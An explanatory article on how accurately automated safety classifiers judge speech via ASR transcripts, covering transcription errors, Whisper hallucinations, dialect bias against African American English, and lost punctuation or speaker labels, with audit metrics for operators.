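# Reliability of automated safety classifiers on noisy speech transcripts and dialects

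## How a safety classifier judges speech

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for harm, such as threats, hate or sexual content. Most of these models work on text, so speech is often judged by a cascaded system, in which automatic speech recognition (ASR) transcribes the recording and a text classifier scores the transcript. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) call this the traditional approach in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*. *Beyond Content* (2026), which introduces a dataset of toxic speech, reports that most moderation on social platforms still relies on text.

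Games with voice chat are among the heaviest users of these classifiers. Roblox, a platform for user-made games, handles millions of minutes of speech a day in 30 languages, and its internal safety systems process 10,000 requests a second at peak, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). Voice assistants need similar checks. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a cascade in which the company ran its existing text moderation model over transcripts of the user's speech and the assistant's answer, and blocked the answer if either looked harmful. For its newer voice models, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) mentions "active classifiers" that can halt a conversation, but does not specify whether they work from transcripts or from sound. A safety classifier is called a monitor when it runs continuously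 over conversations in this way and its flags trigger a record, a review or a block.

### From a spoken sentence to a flag

In this invented example, a player in a shooting game has just lost to the same opponent for the fifth time. Laughing, the player tells a teammate, "He cold with that sniper. He be killing me every round." "Cold" is praise here, and "killing me" means killing the player's character in the game.

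The microphone picks up the player's voice and laugh together with gunfire from the game. The ASR software chooses the words that best fit the sounds, and it can substitute, insert or delete words by mistake. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, gives the example of "recognize speech" being transcribed as "wreck a nice beach". Word error rate, the usual summary of such mistakes, counts them against a transcript that a person has made or corrected. Suppose the software transcribes the player's remark as "he called with that sniper he'll be killing me". It has got two words wrong and missed the last two because of the gunfire. The transcript also leaves out the laugh and the pause between the sentences. A comment on how the game usually goes now looks like a report of somebody's plans.

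Suppose the classifier gives this text a score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system flags any score at or above the operator's threshold of 0.5, so it flags the player. Policy determines what happens next. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes a separate model that chooses the consequence, starting with warnings and moving to harsher measures if the behavior persists.

Transcription can also hide harm. If a player said "I'm going to kill you" and meant it, but the software wrote "call you", a classifier working only from the text could not recover the threat. Even a perfect transcript might not have kept the joking player from being flagged, since it would still contain "sniper" and "killing".

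Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, estimate that running two models in sequence, as a cascade does, takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, which is noticeable in live conversation. They work for Emvo, a company promoting a design that skips the transcript, so their list of drawbacks is also a sales argument. Still, the loss of vocal information is real, and *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measures its effect on a related task, in which voice agents decide whether to carry out a spoken request. When 23 such systems worked from their own transcripts, they acted unsafely on 54% of the calls where the speaker's voice should have made them hold off. Adding the audio detectably lowered that rate for only 11 of the 23. These systems were taking actions rather than labeling harm, so the figures do not transfer to safety classifiers, but they do suggest that a model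 given the audio will not necessarily use it.

### What does the scoring

The simplest safety classifier is a word list. ETOX, one of the systems that Bell and colleagues compared, matches words against lists of toxic terms in 200 languages. It cannot distinguish between the senses of an ambiguous word. A list that included "killing" would flag the player's sentence whatever it meant.

A trained toxicity detector learns from examples that people have labeled. Detoxify, a widely used detector, learned from Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments, another collection of online comments, and it returns a continuous score. Developers often use it in a cascade without modifying it. For example, *Forgive or forget* (2026), a study of hateful content in audio search, uses Detoxify to score transcripts produced by Silero, a lightweight speech-to-text model.

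Guard models are language models that developers have trained to label the inputs or outputs of another AI system as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard are examples. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, most of them first make the two-way decision and name a category of harm only if the verdict is "unsafe". The verdict is a generated word, so a score has to come from the raw values *z* that the model assigns to the two candidate words:

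$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability. The classifier is calibrated if verdicts given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, and likewise at other confidence levels.

An operator can also prompt a general language model to act as judge instead of using a specially trained guard model. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because they receive much the same prompt. The guard-model prompts that *AgentDoG* (2026) reproduces typically set out a safety policy or a list of harm categories, supply the conversation and ask for a verdict in a fixed format. A prompted judge is easy to adapt, because the operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph, but unlike a guard model it has not been trained on labeled examples of the task.

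Other classifiers take in the audio itself. Roblox's latest open model gives a clip one score for each of eight kinds of violation, without transcribing it first. It is meant for clips of up to 15 seconds but accepts up to 30. Meta's MuTox uses both the audio and a transcript. *AudioGuard* (2026) pairs a transcript classifier with a separate one for voices and sound events.

### Amazon's toxic-speech service

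Amazon Transcribe Toxicity Detection is a commercial product that analyzes both voice and text. According to the AWS service card for the release current in November 2023, the product splits a recording into segments, measures the acoustic features of each, transcribes the speech and extracts features from the text, then combines both sets of features with the conversational context. It gives each segment an overall toxicity score and a score for each of seven categories, including profanity, insults, and violence or threat. AWS's current developer guide, *Detecting toxic speech*, defines a segment as the speech between natural pauses and lists tone and pitch as the vocal cues. The service supports only US English and processes only finished recordings, so it cannot interrupt a live conversation.

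The customer chooses the threshold. AWS suggests starting at 0.5 and adjusting it in steps of 0.05. On the card, AWS mistakenly recommends "higher thresholds" to customers who want a more inclusive environment. The service flags only speech that scores above the threshold, so customers who want stricter moderation need a lower one.

AWS also tested the service on natural, non-toxic speech from people in 65 demographic groups, and it correctly labeled at least 94% of examples for every group. For toxic speech, AWS used synthetic statements, partly to spare people from reading them aloud. At a threshold of 0.6, the service detected at least 61% of these statements for each identity group mentioned. In the card, AWS estimates that over a five-turn conversation, the service has a 90% chance of detecting a speaker who uses toxic language and a 23% chance of penalizing one who does not. AWS calls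 the second figure low, though it means penalizing nearly one harmless speaker in four. An error rate of about 5% per turn would produce that figure if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

### Counting the mistakes

Four terms cover most of what follows, and a table of counts makes them concrete. The counts below are reconstructed from the English results on the model card from Roblox, which reports recall of 67.9% and precision of 68.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those three rates fit together only if about 3% of the test clips were harmful, which for 10,000 clips gives roughly this:

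| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips | 210 | 100 | 310 |
| Harmless clips | 97 | 9,593 | 9,690 |

The 97 harmless clips that the classifier flagged are false positives. The false-positive rate (FPR) is their share of all harmless clips, 97 out of 9,690, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful clips that the classifier flagged, 210 out of 310, or 68%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 210 out of 307, or 68%. Precision and recall match only by coincidence in this test set, because precision drops as harm becomes rarer even when the classifier stays the same. Almost a third of the flags here are wrong, even with an FPR of 1%.

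For the speaker, a false positive can mean a warning, a muted microphone or a conversation that stops halfway. Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, uses a product called ToxMod to detect violations in the game's voice chat. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports over 8 million warnings and more than 8.3 million enforcements, such as restrictions on chat, across voice, text and usernames, but gives no count of mistaken penalties. Activision later found about 40% less exposure to harmful voice chat than in comparable earlier periods (Kicevski, 2026, *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure*). That reduction is good for players, but it doesn't show how many were wrongly muted.

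False flags take up reviewers' time, lead to appeals and drive away customers. At 10,000 requests a second, a false positive rate of 1% would produce up to 100 false flags every second. This estimate combines two published figures, and Roblox may well run its internal systems at a different threshold. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported in July that a fault at the chat service Discord may have led to around 8,200 erroneous bans. The fault was a software bug unrelated to voice classifiers, but the effect on a banned user would be much the same.

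### Comments, prompts and talk

These rates describe performance only on the data used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it meets in use. A cascaded system almost inevitably encounters it because it applies a text classifier to transcribed speech. A written comment has one author, who chose the spelling and punctuation and could reread it before posting. A chat prompt is usually a request to a machine. Transcribed talk has false starts and half-sentences, often involves several people referring to things only they can see, and also contains ASR errors.

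Liu and colleagues point out that conversations with language models differ from the online comments that older moderation tools work on, which is one reason developers built guard models. Speech transcripts differ from both. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), a comparison of classifiers on written game chat, suggests as future work that transcription would let existing text moderation models handle voice. This is technically possible, but results on typed chat cannot show how accurate the models would be on transcripts.

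Classifiers that use audio have a similar problem. Ranjan and colleagues report 99.16% accuracy on 947 test clips, but voice actors recorded the clips in studios. Of the seven malicious clips that the model missed, four had heavy background noise. Its only false positive was a clip with a non-native accent and two people talking at once. One clip is too few to show whether accents cause errors, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not document which accents their training data contained.

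### Dialect and African American English

A dialect is a variety of a language that a regional or social group speaks, with its own regular patterns of grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. An accent covers only pronunciation. Everyone speaks a dialect, including people whose dialect is considered standard.

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many African Americans. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) traces it to contact between British-based dialects, African languages and, in some cases, creoles among enslaved Africans and their descendants. Two of its grammatical features appear in the game player's remark. "He cold" leaves out "is", which AAE allows in the present tense and linguists call the null copula. "He be killing me" uses the habitual *be* to mark something that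 happens regularly, whereas "He killing me" would describe what is happening right now. Standard English has no separate verb form for that distinction, and an ASR system with little AAE in its training data may well transcribe "he be" as "he'll be", which changes the meaning. AAE speakers also often simplify consonant clusters at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes" and "cold" sounds close to "coal".

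*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found that five prominent ASR systems made more errors on AAE speakers than on white American speakers, and that the habitual *be* raised the error rate. One of those studies found that simplified consonant clusters contributed to AAE-related errors more often than any other feature. Bell and colleagues also cite work showing that many text classifiers are more likely to treat AAE as toxic. A cascade can therefore disadvantage AAE speakers at both steps, but evidence about each step separately does not establish how large the combined effect is.

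The way vendors describe dialect can obscure the difficulty. The service card for AWS's toxicity service lists dialects and accents, along with background noise, among the variations the service should ignore. It also lists vocabulary, slang, grammar and pronunciation among the variations that help identify toxic intent. A dialect consists of these features, so a system cannot fully ignore dialect while using them. The card names Lowland South and New York City as examples of the regional dialects AWS considers, but it does not name AAE. AWS did record speakers' ancestry, but ancestry is a poor stand-in for the dialect a person used on the recording.

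Most research on dialect and safety classifiers concerns African American English (AAE), partly because linguists have described its features in enough detail for testers to know what to vary, and partly because early findings of racial disparity in speech recognition drew researchers to the question. Much remains untested in other dialects, including those of Spanish and Arabic as well as Scottish, Indian, Nigerian and Chicano English, which each differ from the standard in their own ways. Some findings may carry over to Irish and Caribbean English, which also have a habitual *be*, but this needs testing. AAE itself varies by region, as *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes, so a result from speakers in one city may not hold in another. Published accuracy figures rarely show how performance varies by dialect. Roblox's model card reports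 recall ranging from 29.5% for Czech to 75.2% for Polish at the same false positive rate, but it has only one row for English.

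## Measuring what transcription changes

In a cascaded system every transcription error reaches the classifier, so an audit should begin with the transcript. The auditor draws a sample of recordings from the service itself, has a person write a reference transcript for each, and runs the ASR software on the same recordings with its usual settings. An alignment program then matches the two texts word by word and counts the ASR software's errors. Word error rate (WER) combines the counts:

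$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and *N* is the number of words in the reference transcript.

### One wrong word in twenty

Suppose someone says, "Tell your brother to stay at the house because I am going to call him as soon as I finish," and the ASR software writes "kill" for "call". The transcript now reads as a death threat, but with only one wrong word in twenty, its WER is 5%. That is a good score. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on recorded interviews, and the best had a WER of 6% on speakers without a language disorder.

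WER gives every word the same weight, but a safety classifier's output may depend on just one. If the software had written "a house" for "the house", WER would still have been 5%, but the meaning would have survived. A transcript that dropped "the", "because", "am" and the first "as" would have a WER of 20% and still describe a phone call.

The score also depends on how the auditor prepares the texts. Auditors usually convert both to lower case and strip the punctuation, and some also remove fillers such as "um", half-finished words and repetitions. Mei's team found that this tidying can change which system scores better. For speakers with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, OpenAI's ASR model Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon's service when the auditors changed little, but more errors when they removed all the fillers and repetitions. A safety audit should score the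 version that the classifier receives. Standard WER already ignores punctuation and mistakes about who was speaking, and further tidying can erase other differences that affect the classifier's verdict.

Averages also hide differences between groups of speakers. Across the six services, WER averaged 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for speakers with fluent aphasia and 21% for speakers with non-fluent aphasia, so an overall figure would have been wrong for all three groups.

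### Counting harmful words directly

A more useful number for this purpose is how many harm-related words transcription adds or removes. This is a suggestion rather than an established metric, but it needs only the alignment that WER already uses and a list of words likely to set off the classifier:

$$\text{harm words inserted per 1,000} = \frac{1000 \times H_{\text{in}}}{N} \qquad \text{harm words deleted per 1,000} = \frac{1000 \times H_{\text{out}}}{N}$$

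*H*<sub>in</sub> counts listed words that appear in the ASR transcript where the reference has a different word or none, so a substitution such as "kill" for "call" counts as an insertion of harm. *H*<sub>out</sub> counts listed words that a speaker said but the ASR transcript lacks. The two rates should be kept separate because the first leads to false positives and the second to missed harm.

Suppose an auditor aligns 50,000 words and finds 30 harm words inserted and 45 deleted, or 0.6 insertions and 0.9 deletions per thousand words. Even this low insertion rate matters. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a ten-minute conversation has about 1,500 words, and its transcript would contain an average of 0.9 harm words that nobody said. The deletion rate should be reported with the number of harm words people actually spoke, because in a sample with almost none it would be close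 to zero however bad the software was. If people spoke 200 harm words, the software lost 45 of them, or 22.5%.

A word list misses changes that involve only ordinary words. It won't catch the software dropping "not" from "I'm not going to hurt him" or changing "he be" to "he'll be". The auditor should also check negations and verb tenses, and read a sample of the remaining differences.

### Children's videos

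The clearest evidence that ASR software inserts offensive words comes from videos for small children, where almost nobody swears. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected 7,013 English-language videos from 24 popular YouTube Kids channels. They compared two transcripts of each video, one from YouTube's automatic captions and one from Amazon Transcribe, and searched both for words unsuitable for children.

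The researchers had no reference transcripts for the whole collection, so they could not tell from a match alone whether somebody had said the word. They removed from their list any word that occurred five or more times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated for general audiences, such as "dog", "fairy" and "shoot", which left 1,301 words. (An auditor with reference transcripts can keep such words, since an innocent use appears in both transcripts and cancels out.) Some of the remaining words were still ambiguous, such as "ho", which could come from a Santa Claus video, so the researchers also picked out 16 words that are inappropriate in any context.

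Nearly one video in ten had at least one of those 16 words in one of its transcripts. The counts for the individual channels add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube. The study does not establish whether YouTube's software misheard fewer words or filtered more of them out.

Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen clips whose transcripts contained one of five strong words, and they did not hear the word in any of the clips. The software had turned "craft" and "crab" into "crap", a "beach towel" into a "bitch towel", and "strong and brave like Heracles" into "strong and rape like Heracles". Background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and second-language speakers seemed to contribute, though the researchers offer these as illustrations and did not measure their effects.

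Amazon Transcribe gives each word a confidence score, and many of the unsuitable words had high scores. An operator who discards low-confidence words will therefore still pass many of these errors on to the classifier. Ramesh and colleagues show the scores only in a plot, so the exact share of unsuitable words with high scores is unknown.

One possible cause is the text that language technology is trained on. When the researchers gave the language model BERT the sentence "I love ___" with the options "corn" and "porn", it rated "porn" as more likely. Commercial ASR systems may make similar predictions, but their inner workings are not public.

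### Text that nobody spoke

ASR software can replace a word with one that sounds similar, such as writing "crap" for "craft". It can also write whole sentences that correspond to nothing in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. Some of the children's videos contained no speech, but the services often produced transcripts for them.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) explains how Whisper can invent text. The model writes its transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and from what it has already written. When the audio contains little speech, the model can continue from the text alone and still produce fluent sentences. The part of the model that predicts the text also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and Whisper's default cut-off for rejecting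 a clip is 0.6. If the estimate is too low, the invented text stays in the transcript.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invented text when transcribing ordinary interviews. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 clips, 5,335 of them from people with aphasia, through Whisper twice. Because invented text tended to change from one run to the next, they looked for clips where the two runs differed and the transcript had more words than the reference, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. Both runs together contained 312 invented passages, roughly 1% of all the transcripts.

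The researchers judged 38% of these passages harmful, but they counted made-up names and illnesses, fake web links and "thank you for watching" as harms. Violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes, which a safety classifier is more likely to flag, appeared in 19% of all the passages. In one clip, a speaker describing a picture said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added text that included "so he killed a number of people".

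Nineteen percent of 312 is about 59 passages in some 26,000 transcripts, or around 2 in every 1,000. That is far less alarming than 38%, but a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% flags only 10 harmless items in 1,000. If it also flagged all of these passages, its false flags would rise by about a fifth.

Pauses seem to be part of the cause. Recordings from people with aphasia had no voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the others, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the aphasia group's clips and 1.2% of the other group's. By December 2023, after an update that made Whisper skip silence, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the same clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. However, they had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison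 favored its competitors. Mei and colleagues, whose transcripts date from October 2023, also found invented text only in Whisper's output, in at least 0.9% of clips.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, used recordings with no speech, so any text was an error. They gave Whisper's large-v3 model 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Most of the invented text was harmless. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" together made up 35% of it, probably because the model learned from video subtitles. The team also found obscene and threatening lines but did not report how common they were.

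WER cannot measure text invented for a recording without speech, because *N*, the number of words actually spoken, is zero and the formula divides by it. When the team added noise before and after short spoken recordings, WER reached 105%, which is possible because each invented word counts as an error without adding to *N*. An audit therefore needs a separate count of non-speech clips for which the transcriber returns text.

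### Why the rates differ so much

Other researchers have published rates for invented text as the starting point for attempts to suppress it. Besides Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, they include Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, and *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which covers newer systems from other developers. The results range from about 1% to 87%:

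| Source | System | Audio | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, spring 2023 | Interviews | 1.4% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Whisper small | City sounds | 12.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Four non-Whisper systems | Noise | 25.2% to 35.5% |
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Whisper large-v3 | City sounds | 76.1% |
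| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech test set | 86.9% |

Most of the variation in how often the software invents text comes from the audio. Interview clips are mostly speech, which leaves few gaps for the software to fill with invented text, while the other test sets contain no speech. The model also matters, and a bigger one is not necessarily safer. On the same city sounds, Whisper large-v3 invented text six times as often as Whisper small.

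The length of a clip also changes the rate. Barański's team cut or joined 200 recordings to different lengths, and Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. In tests on speech with added noise, setting Whisper to track five candidate transcripts at a time instead of one raised the rate from about 20% to 28%.

The two teams also counted different things. Barański's team counted any output that contained letters or numbers, including a lone "oh". Koenecke's team counted an output only if two runs differed by several words, so they would have missed a stock phrase that came out the same both times. They acknowledge that their count is probably too low for this reason.

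None of these rates can be applied to another service, so an operator has to test its own software on silence, keyboard noise, music and game sounds, in clips of the length it normally uses. Suppose a fifth of the clips from open microphones contain no speech and the software writes text for 40% of those. Then 8% of these clips will produce invented text. Most of it will be polite phrases that no classifier would flag, but they will still be recorded as something a user said.

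### How much worse ASR is on some dialects

Invented text can affect anyone who pauses while speaking, but other transcription errors are more common for speakers of particular dialects. In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews, matching the speakers for age and gender. WER averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The Black speakers used AAE to varying degrees, and the gap was wider for those who used more of it. The gap was just as wide when people from both groups said identical phrases, so the team attributed it to how the systems processed sound rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar.

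For a safety classifier, the worst transcripts may matter more than the average. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the five systems tested got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples and in fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. The average error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers, but transcripts this poor were at least ten times as common. The five systems are now outdated, so these results are weak evidence about current products.

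*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, a November 2026 study by Hamid Mojarad and Kevin Tang, measures the separate effects of two AAE features, the missing "is" or "are" and the shortened consonant cluster ("tes" for "test"). The researchers ran five openly available systems on 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between pauses) from interviews with 223 African American speakers, recorded between 1966 and 2019. Overall WER ranged from 28.5% for a small Whisper model to 56.4% for a system built with the older Kaldi toolkit.

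In utterances without word-final clusters, a missing "is" or "are" was associated with a WER 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the system. All five systems were less likely to transcribe a word correctly when its final cluster was shortened. The effect of shortened clusters on the WER of the whole utterance was at most 3.2 points, and in four of the five systems it disappeared once the researchers counted each utterance only once. When both features occurred together, their effects simply added together, although the data are also consistent with a combined effect up to about four points larger than the sum.

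### Why the two features cause different errors

When a speaker shortens a consonant cluster, as in "tes" for "test", the word is still present but sounds different. The software has to choose a word for "tes", and Mojarad and Tang noted in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* that 21 words differ from it by a single sound, including "guess" and "ten". Any resulting error is mostly limited to that word.

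When a speaker leaves out "is", as in "he cold", a system that has learned to predict a verb there may insert one or mistranscribe the neighboring words to make the sentence fit. Word error rate (WER) can exaggerate such errors in short utterances. Transcribing "She happy" as "She's happy" gets one of two words wrong, a WER of 50%, without changing the meaning.

WER may therefore rank the two features in the wrong order for a safety audit. Many of the errors around a missing "is" could be as harmless as "She's happy", while a shortened cluster can produce a different word. "Craft" without its final consonant is one sound away from "crap", the word that turned up in the children's videos. Nobody has tested whether AAE speakers get more of these errors. In Mojarad and Tang's earlier study, sound-alikes made up only 7.9% of the wrong transcriptions of words prone to shortening when the ASR system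 worked without a separate language model.

The measurements for clusters are less certain than those for the missing verb. People checked the missing verbs by hand, but a program decided which clusters were short. It agreed with one human judge on 64% of words and with another on 41%, and the two judges agreed with each other on only 60%. These noisy labels could easily have made the effect look smaller than it is. The study also had no comparison group of white speakers, so it measures the effect of these features within AAE but not the overall gap between dialects.

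Its reference transcripts kept the speakers' grammar, and an audit of African American English speech should do the same. If a transcriber "corrects" "He cold" to "He is cold", a system's output is scored as correct when it adds the "is" and as an error when it accurately records what the speaker said.

### Newer systems

ASR has improved a great deal since 2020, but gaps between accents remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average WER gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

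The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, which covers British Isles accents, it then widened again with each of the last few releases, returning to the long-run average of 9.2 points in the newest system. Choosing the worst accent in each set was bound to produce large gaps, and with only 16 systems, the analysis could miss a modest improvement. Even so, the results show that an operator cannot count on the next release to fix the problem.

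Changing to newer ASR software may make transcripts worse for some speakers. On one set of simple read sentences, Meta's MMS, released in 2023, had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model for people with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language. The increases for the standard US accent were much smaller. Metzger and colleagues connect this to how developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems took any account of accent diversity. An operator who changes ASR software because its average score is better should therefore repeat the audit for each accent and dialect among its users. The eight sets do not include AAE, so it is unclear whether that gap has narrowed since 2020.

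### From wrong words to wrong flags

None of the studies of children's videos, invented text or dialect gaps tested a harm classifier on its transcripts. A wrong word is certain to cause a wrong flag only when the classifier is a word list, the simplest kind, and the word is on it. A list of the 16 strongest words from the YouTube Kids study would have flagged nearly one children's video in ten. A guard model processes the whole sentence, so it may or may not classify "bitch towel" as a transcription mistake.

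Some transcription errors make a harmless sentence look threatening, but others turn it into nonsense that a classifier does not flag, or make a real threat look innocent. A false-positive rate therefore cannot be calculated from WER alone. In 2020, WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, but this does not mean that Black speakers would have received twice as many false flags.

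None of these studies provides evidence on that last kind of error. Videos for toddlers and recordings of traffic contain no threats for the software to drop, and the dialect researchers counted wrong words without checking which ones mattered for safety. As a result, nearly all the published examples show transcription adding harmful content, and they can't be used to estimate how much it removes. To measure either effect, an auditor has to run the same classifier on the ASR transcript and the reference transcript and compare the scores.

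## Testing the effect of missing punctuation and mixed speakers

Because WER ignores punctuation and speaker labels, a transcript can have a WER of zero and still change a classifier's verdict. In these invented examples, the ASR software gets every word right:

| Fault | What people said | What the classifier may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost question mark | "You're going to hurt her?" | you're going to hurt her |
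| Run-on sentences | "He's home already? Shoot. Mark, call me later." | he's home already shoot mark call me later |
| Lost quotation marks | "Then he goes, 'I know where you live.' I moved out." | then he goes i know where you live i moved out |
| Window starts too late | "My character's big line is, 'I'll poison every one of you.'" | I'll poison every one of you. |
| Two speakers merged | A counselor asks, "What does he say to you?" The caller answers, "You're worthless." | One turn: What does he say to you? You're worthless. |
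| Wrong speaker | Ana tells Ben, "I'll break your arm." | The same threat under Ben's name |
| Harm quoted to reject it | "He said people like us should be wiped out. That's disgusting." | The same words, correctly punctuated |

Most of these faults make harmless talk look worse, but the way a transcript is divided can also hide harm. If a window ends after "If you tell anyone about this" and the next begins with "you won't see your kids again", neither half is as clearly a threat as the whole. The classifier can also miss a short threat when the transcription software merges it into another speaker's long, friendly turn.

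Many ASR systems now add punctuation, but they predict it and can get it wrong. A question that ends in a period is as misleading as one with no punctuation mark. An operator should therefore look at its own transcripts before deciding which of these faults to test.

### Punctuation and capital letters

The nearest evidence on harm classifiers comes from tweets. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, and looked for the features behind its mistakes. Replacing periods with a blank placeholder changed 12.1% of its predictions, compared with 7.6% for exclamation marks and 1.8% for a random word or symbol.

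Masking "the" or "is" also changed more than 12% of verdicts, so the effect was not unique to punctuation. The team had picked these words and the punctuation marks because they seemed to influence the classifier. The results don't show how many verdicts changed to toxic and how many changed to non-toxic. Exclamation marks seemed to push this classifier toward a toxic verdict, so a transcript without them could lose correct flags as well as false ones.

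Other studies use real conversations but test a different task, classifying dialogue acts (what an utterance does, such as asking a question or agreeing). In *Context-Aware Neural-Based Dialog Act Classification on Automatically Generated Transcriptions*, Ortega, Li and colleagues (2019) classified dialogue acts in recorded meetings. On transcripts made by people, their model was right 84.7% of the time with punctuation and 81.3% of the time when they removed the punctuation and retrained the model.

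The loss was larger when the training text and the transcripts did not match. A model trained on punctuated text scored 59.2% and 66.1% on unpunctuated transcripts from two ASR systems. The same model trained without punctuation scored 69.3% and 76.2%, about ten points higher. A toxicity detector trained on written comments and applied to unpunctuated speech transcripts has the same kind of mismatch, although nobody has shown that the loss is similar for harm detection.

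*ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam, October 2026) tested six classifiers on nine versions of the same transcripts. It measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally. For a simple classifier based on word counts, removing punctuation lowered macro-F1 by 0.036 (from 0.360) on phone conversations and by 0.078 (from 0.494) on meetings.

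At first, removing punctuation had almost no effect on this classifier, because its default settings already discarded punctuation before the text reached the model. An auditor who strips punctuation and sees no change should check for the same problem.

There is less evidence on capital letters. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam also tested a version that lowercased the text and wrote out colloquial forms but kept the punctuation and the "ums". Scores stayed within 0.013 of the original in all 12 comparisons, which suggests that case matters little for classifying dialogue acts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that existing toxicity classifiers gave high scores to some non-English texts full of capitals and scanning errors, but the language or the errors could explain those scores, and speech transcripts are more likely to have too few capitals than too many.

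### Harmful phrases that people quote

People who report abuse often have to repeat it, and text classifiers handle this badly even when the punctuation is perfect. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, includes 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Perspective, a widely used commercial detector, labeled 84.4% of them hateful, and two models that the researchers trained mislabeled 73.4% and 67.1%. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, mislabeled only 20.2%, but it also missed more than 95% of direct threats, so it probably did well because it flagged very little.

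Later models do better. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of written replies to hate speech, compared with 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of replies with quotation marks and 7.2% of the rest, which doesn't suggest that losing quotation marks in a transcript would raise these rates.

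The percentages imply that only seven of the replies had quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people tend to quote word for word when the language is severe, which could explain the difference. They did not remove the marks from a reply and test it again, so the effect of losing them is unknown. An operator should not assume that ASR software with better punctuation will solve the problem.

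### Windows and turns

The operator or vendor decides how to split a conversation into the pieces a classifier receives. Amazon's service splits at natural pauses, which can produce segments of only two or three words. By contrast, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, notes that OpenAI gives 2,000 characters as the best length for its service. That is around 400 words, or two to three minutes of talk, and may include dozens of turns.

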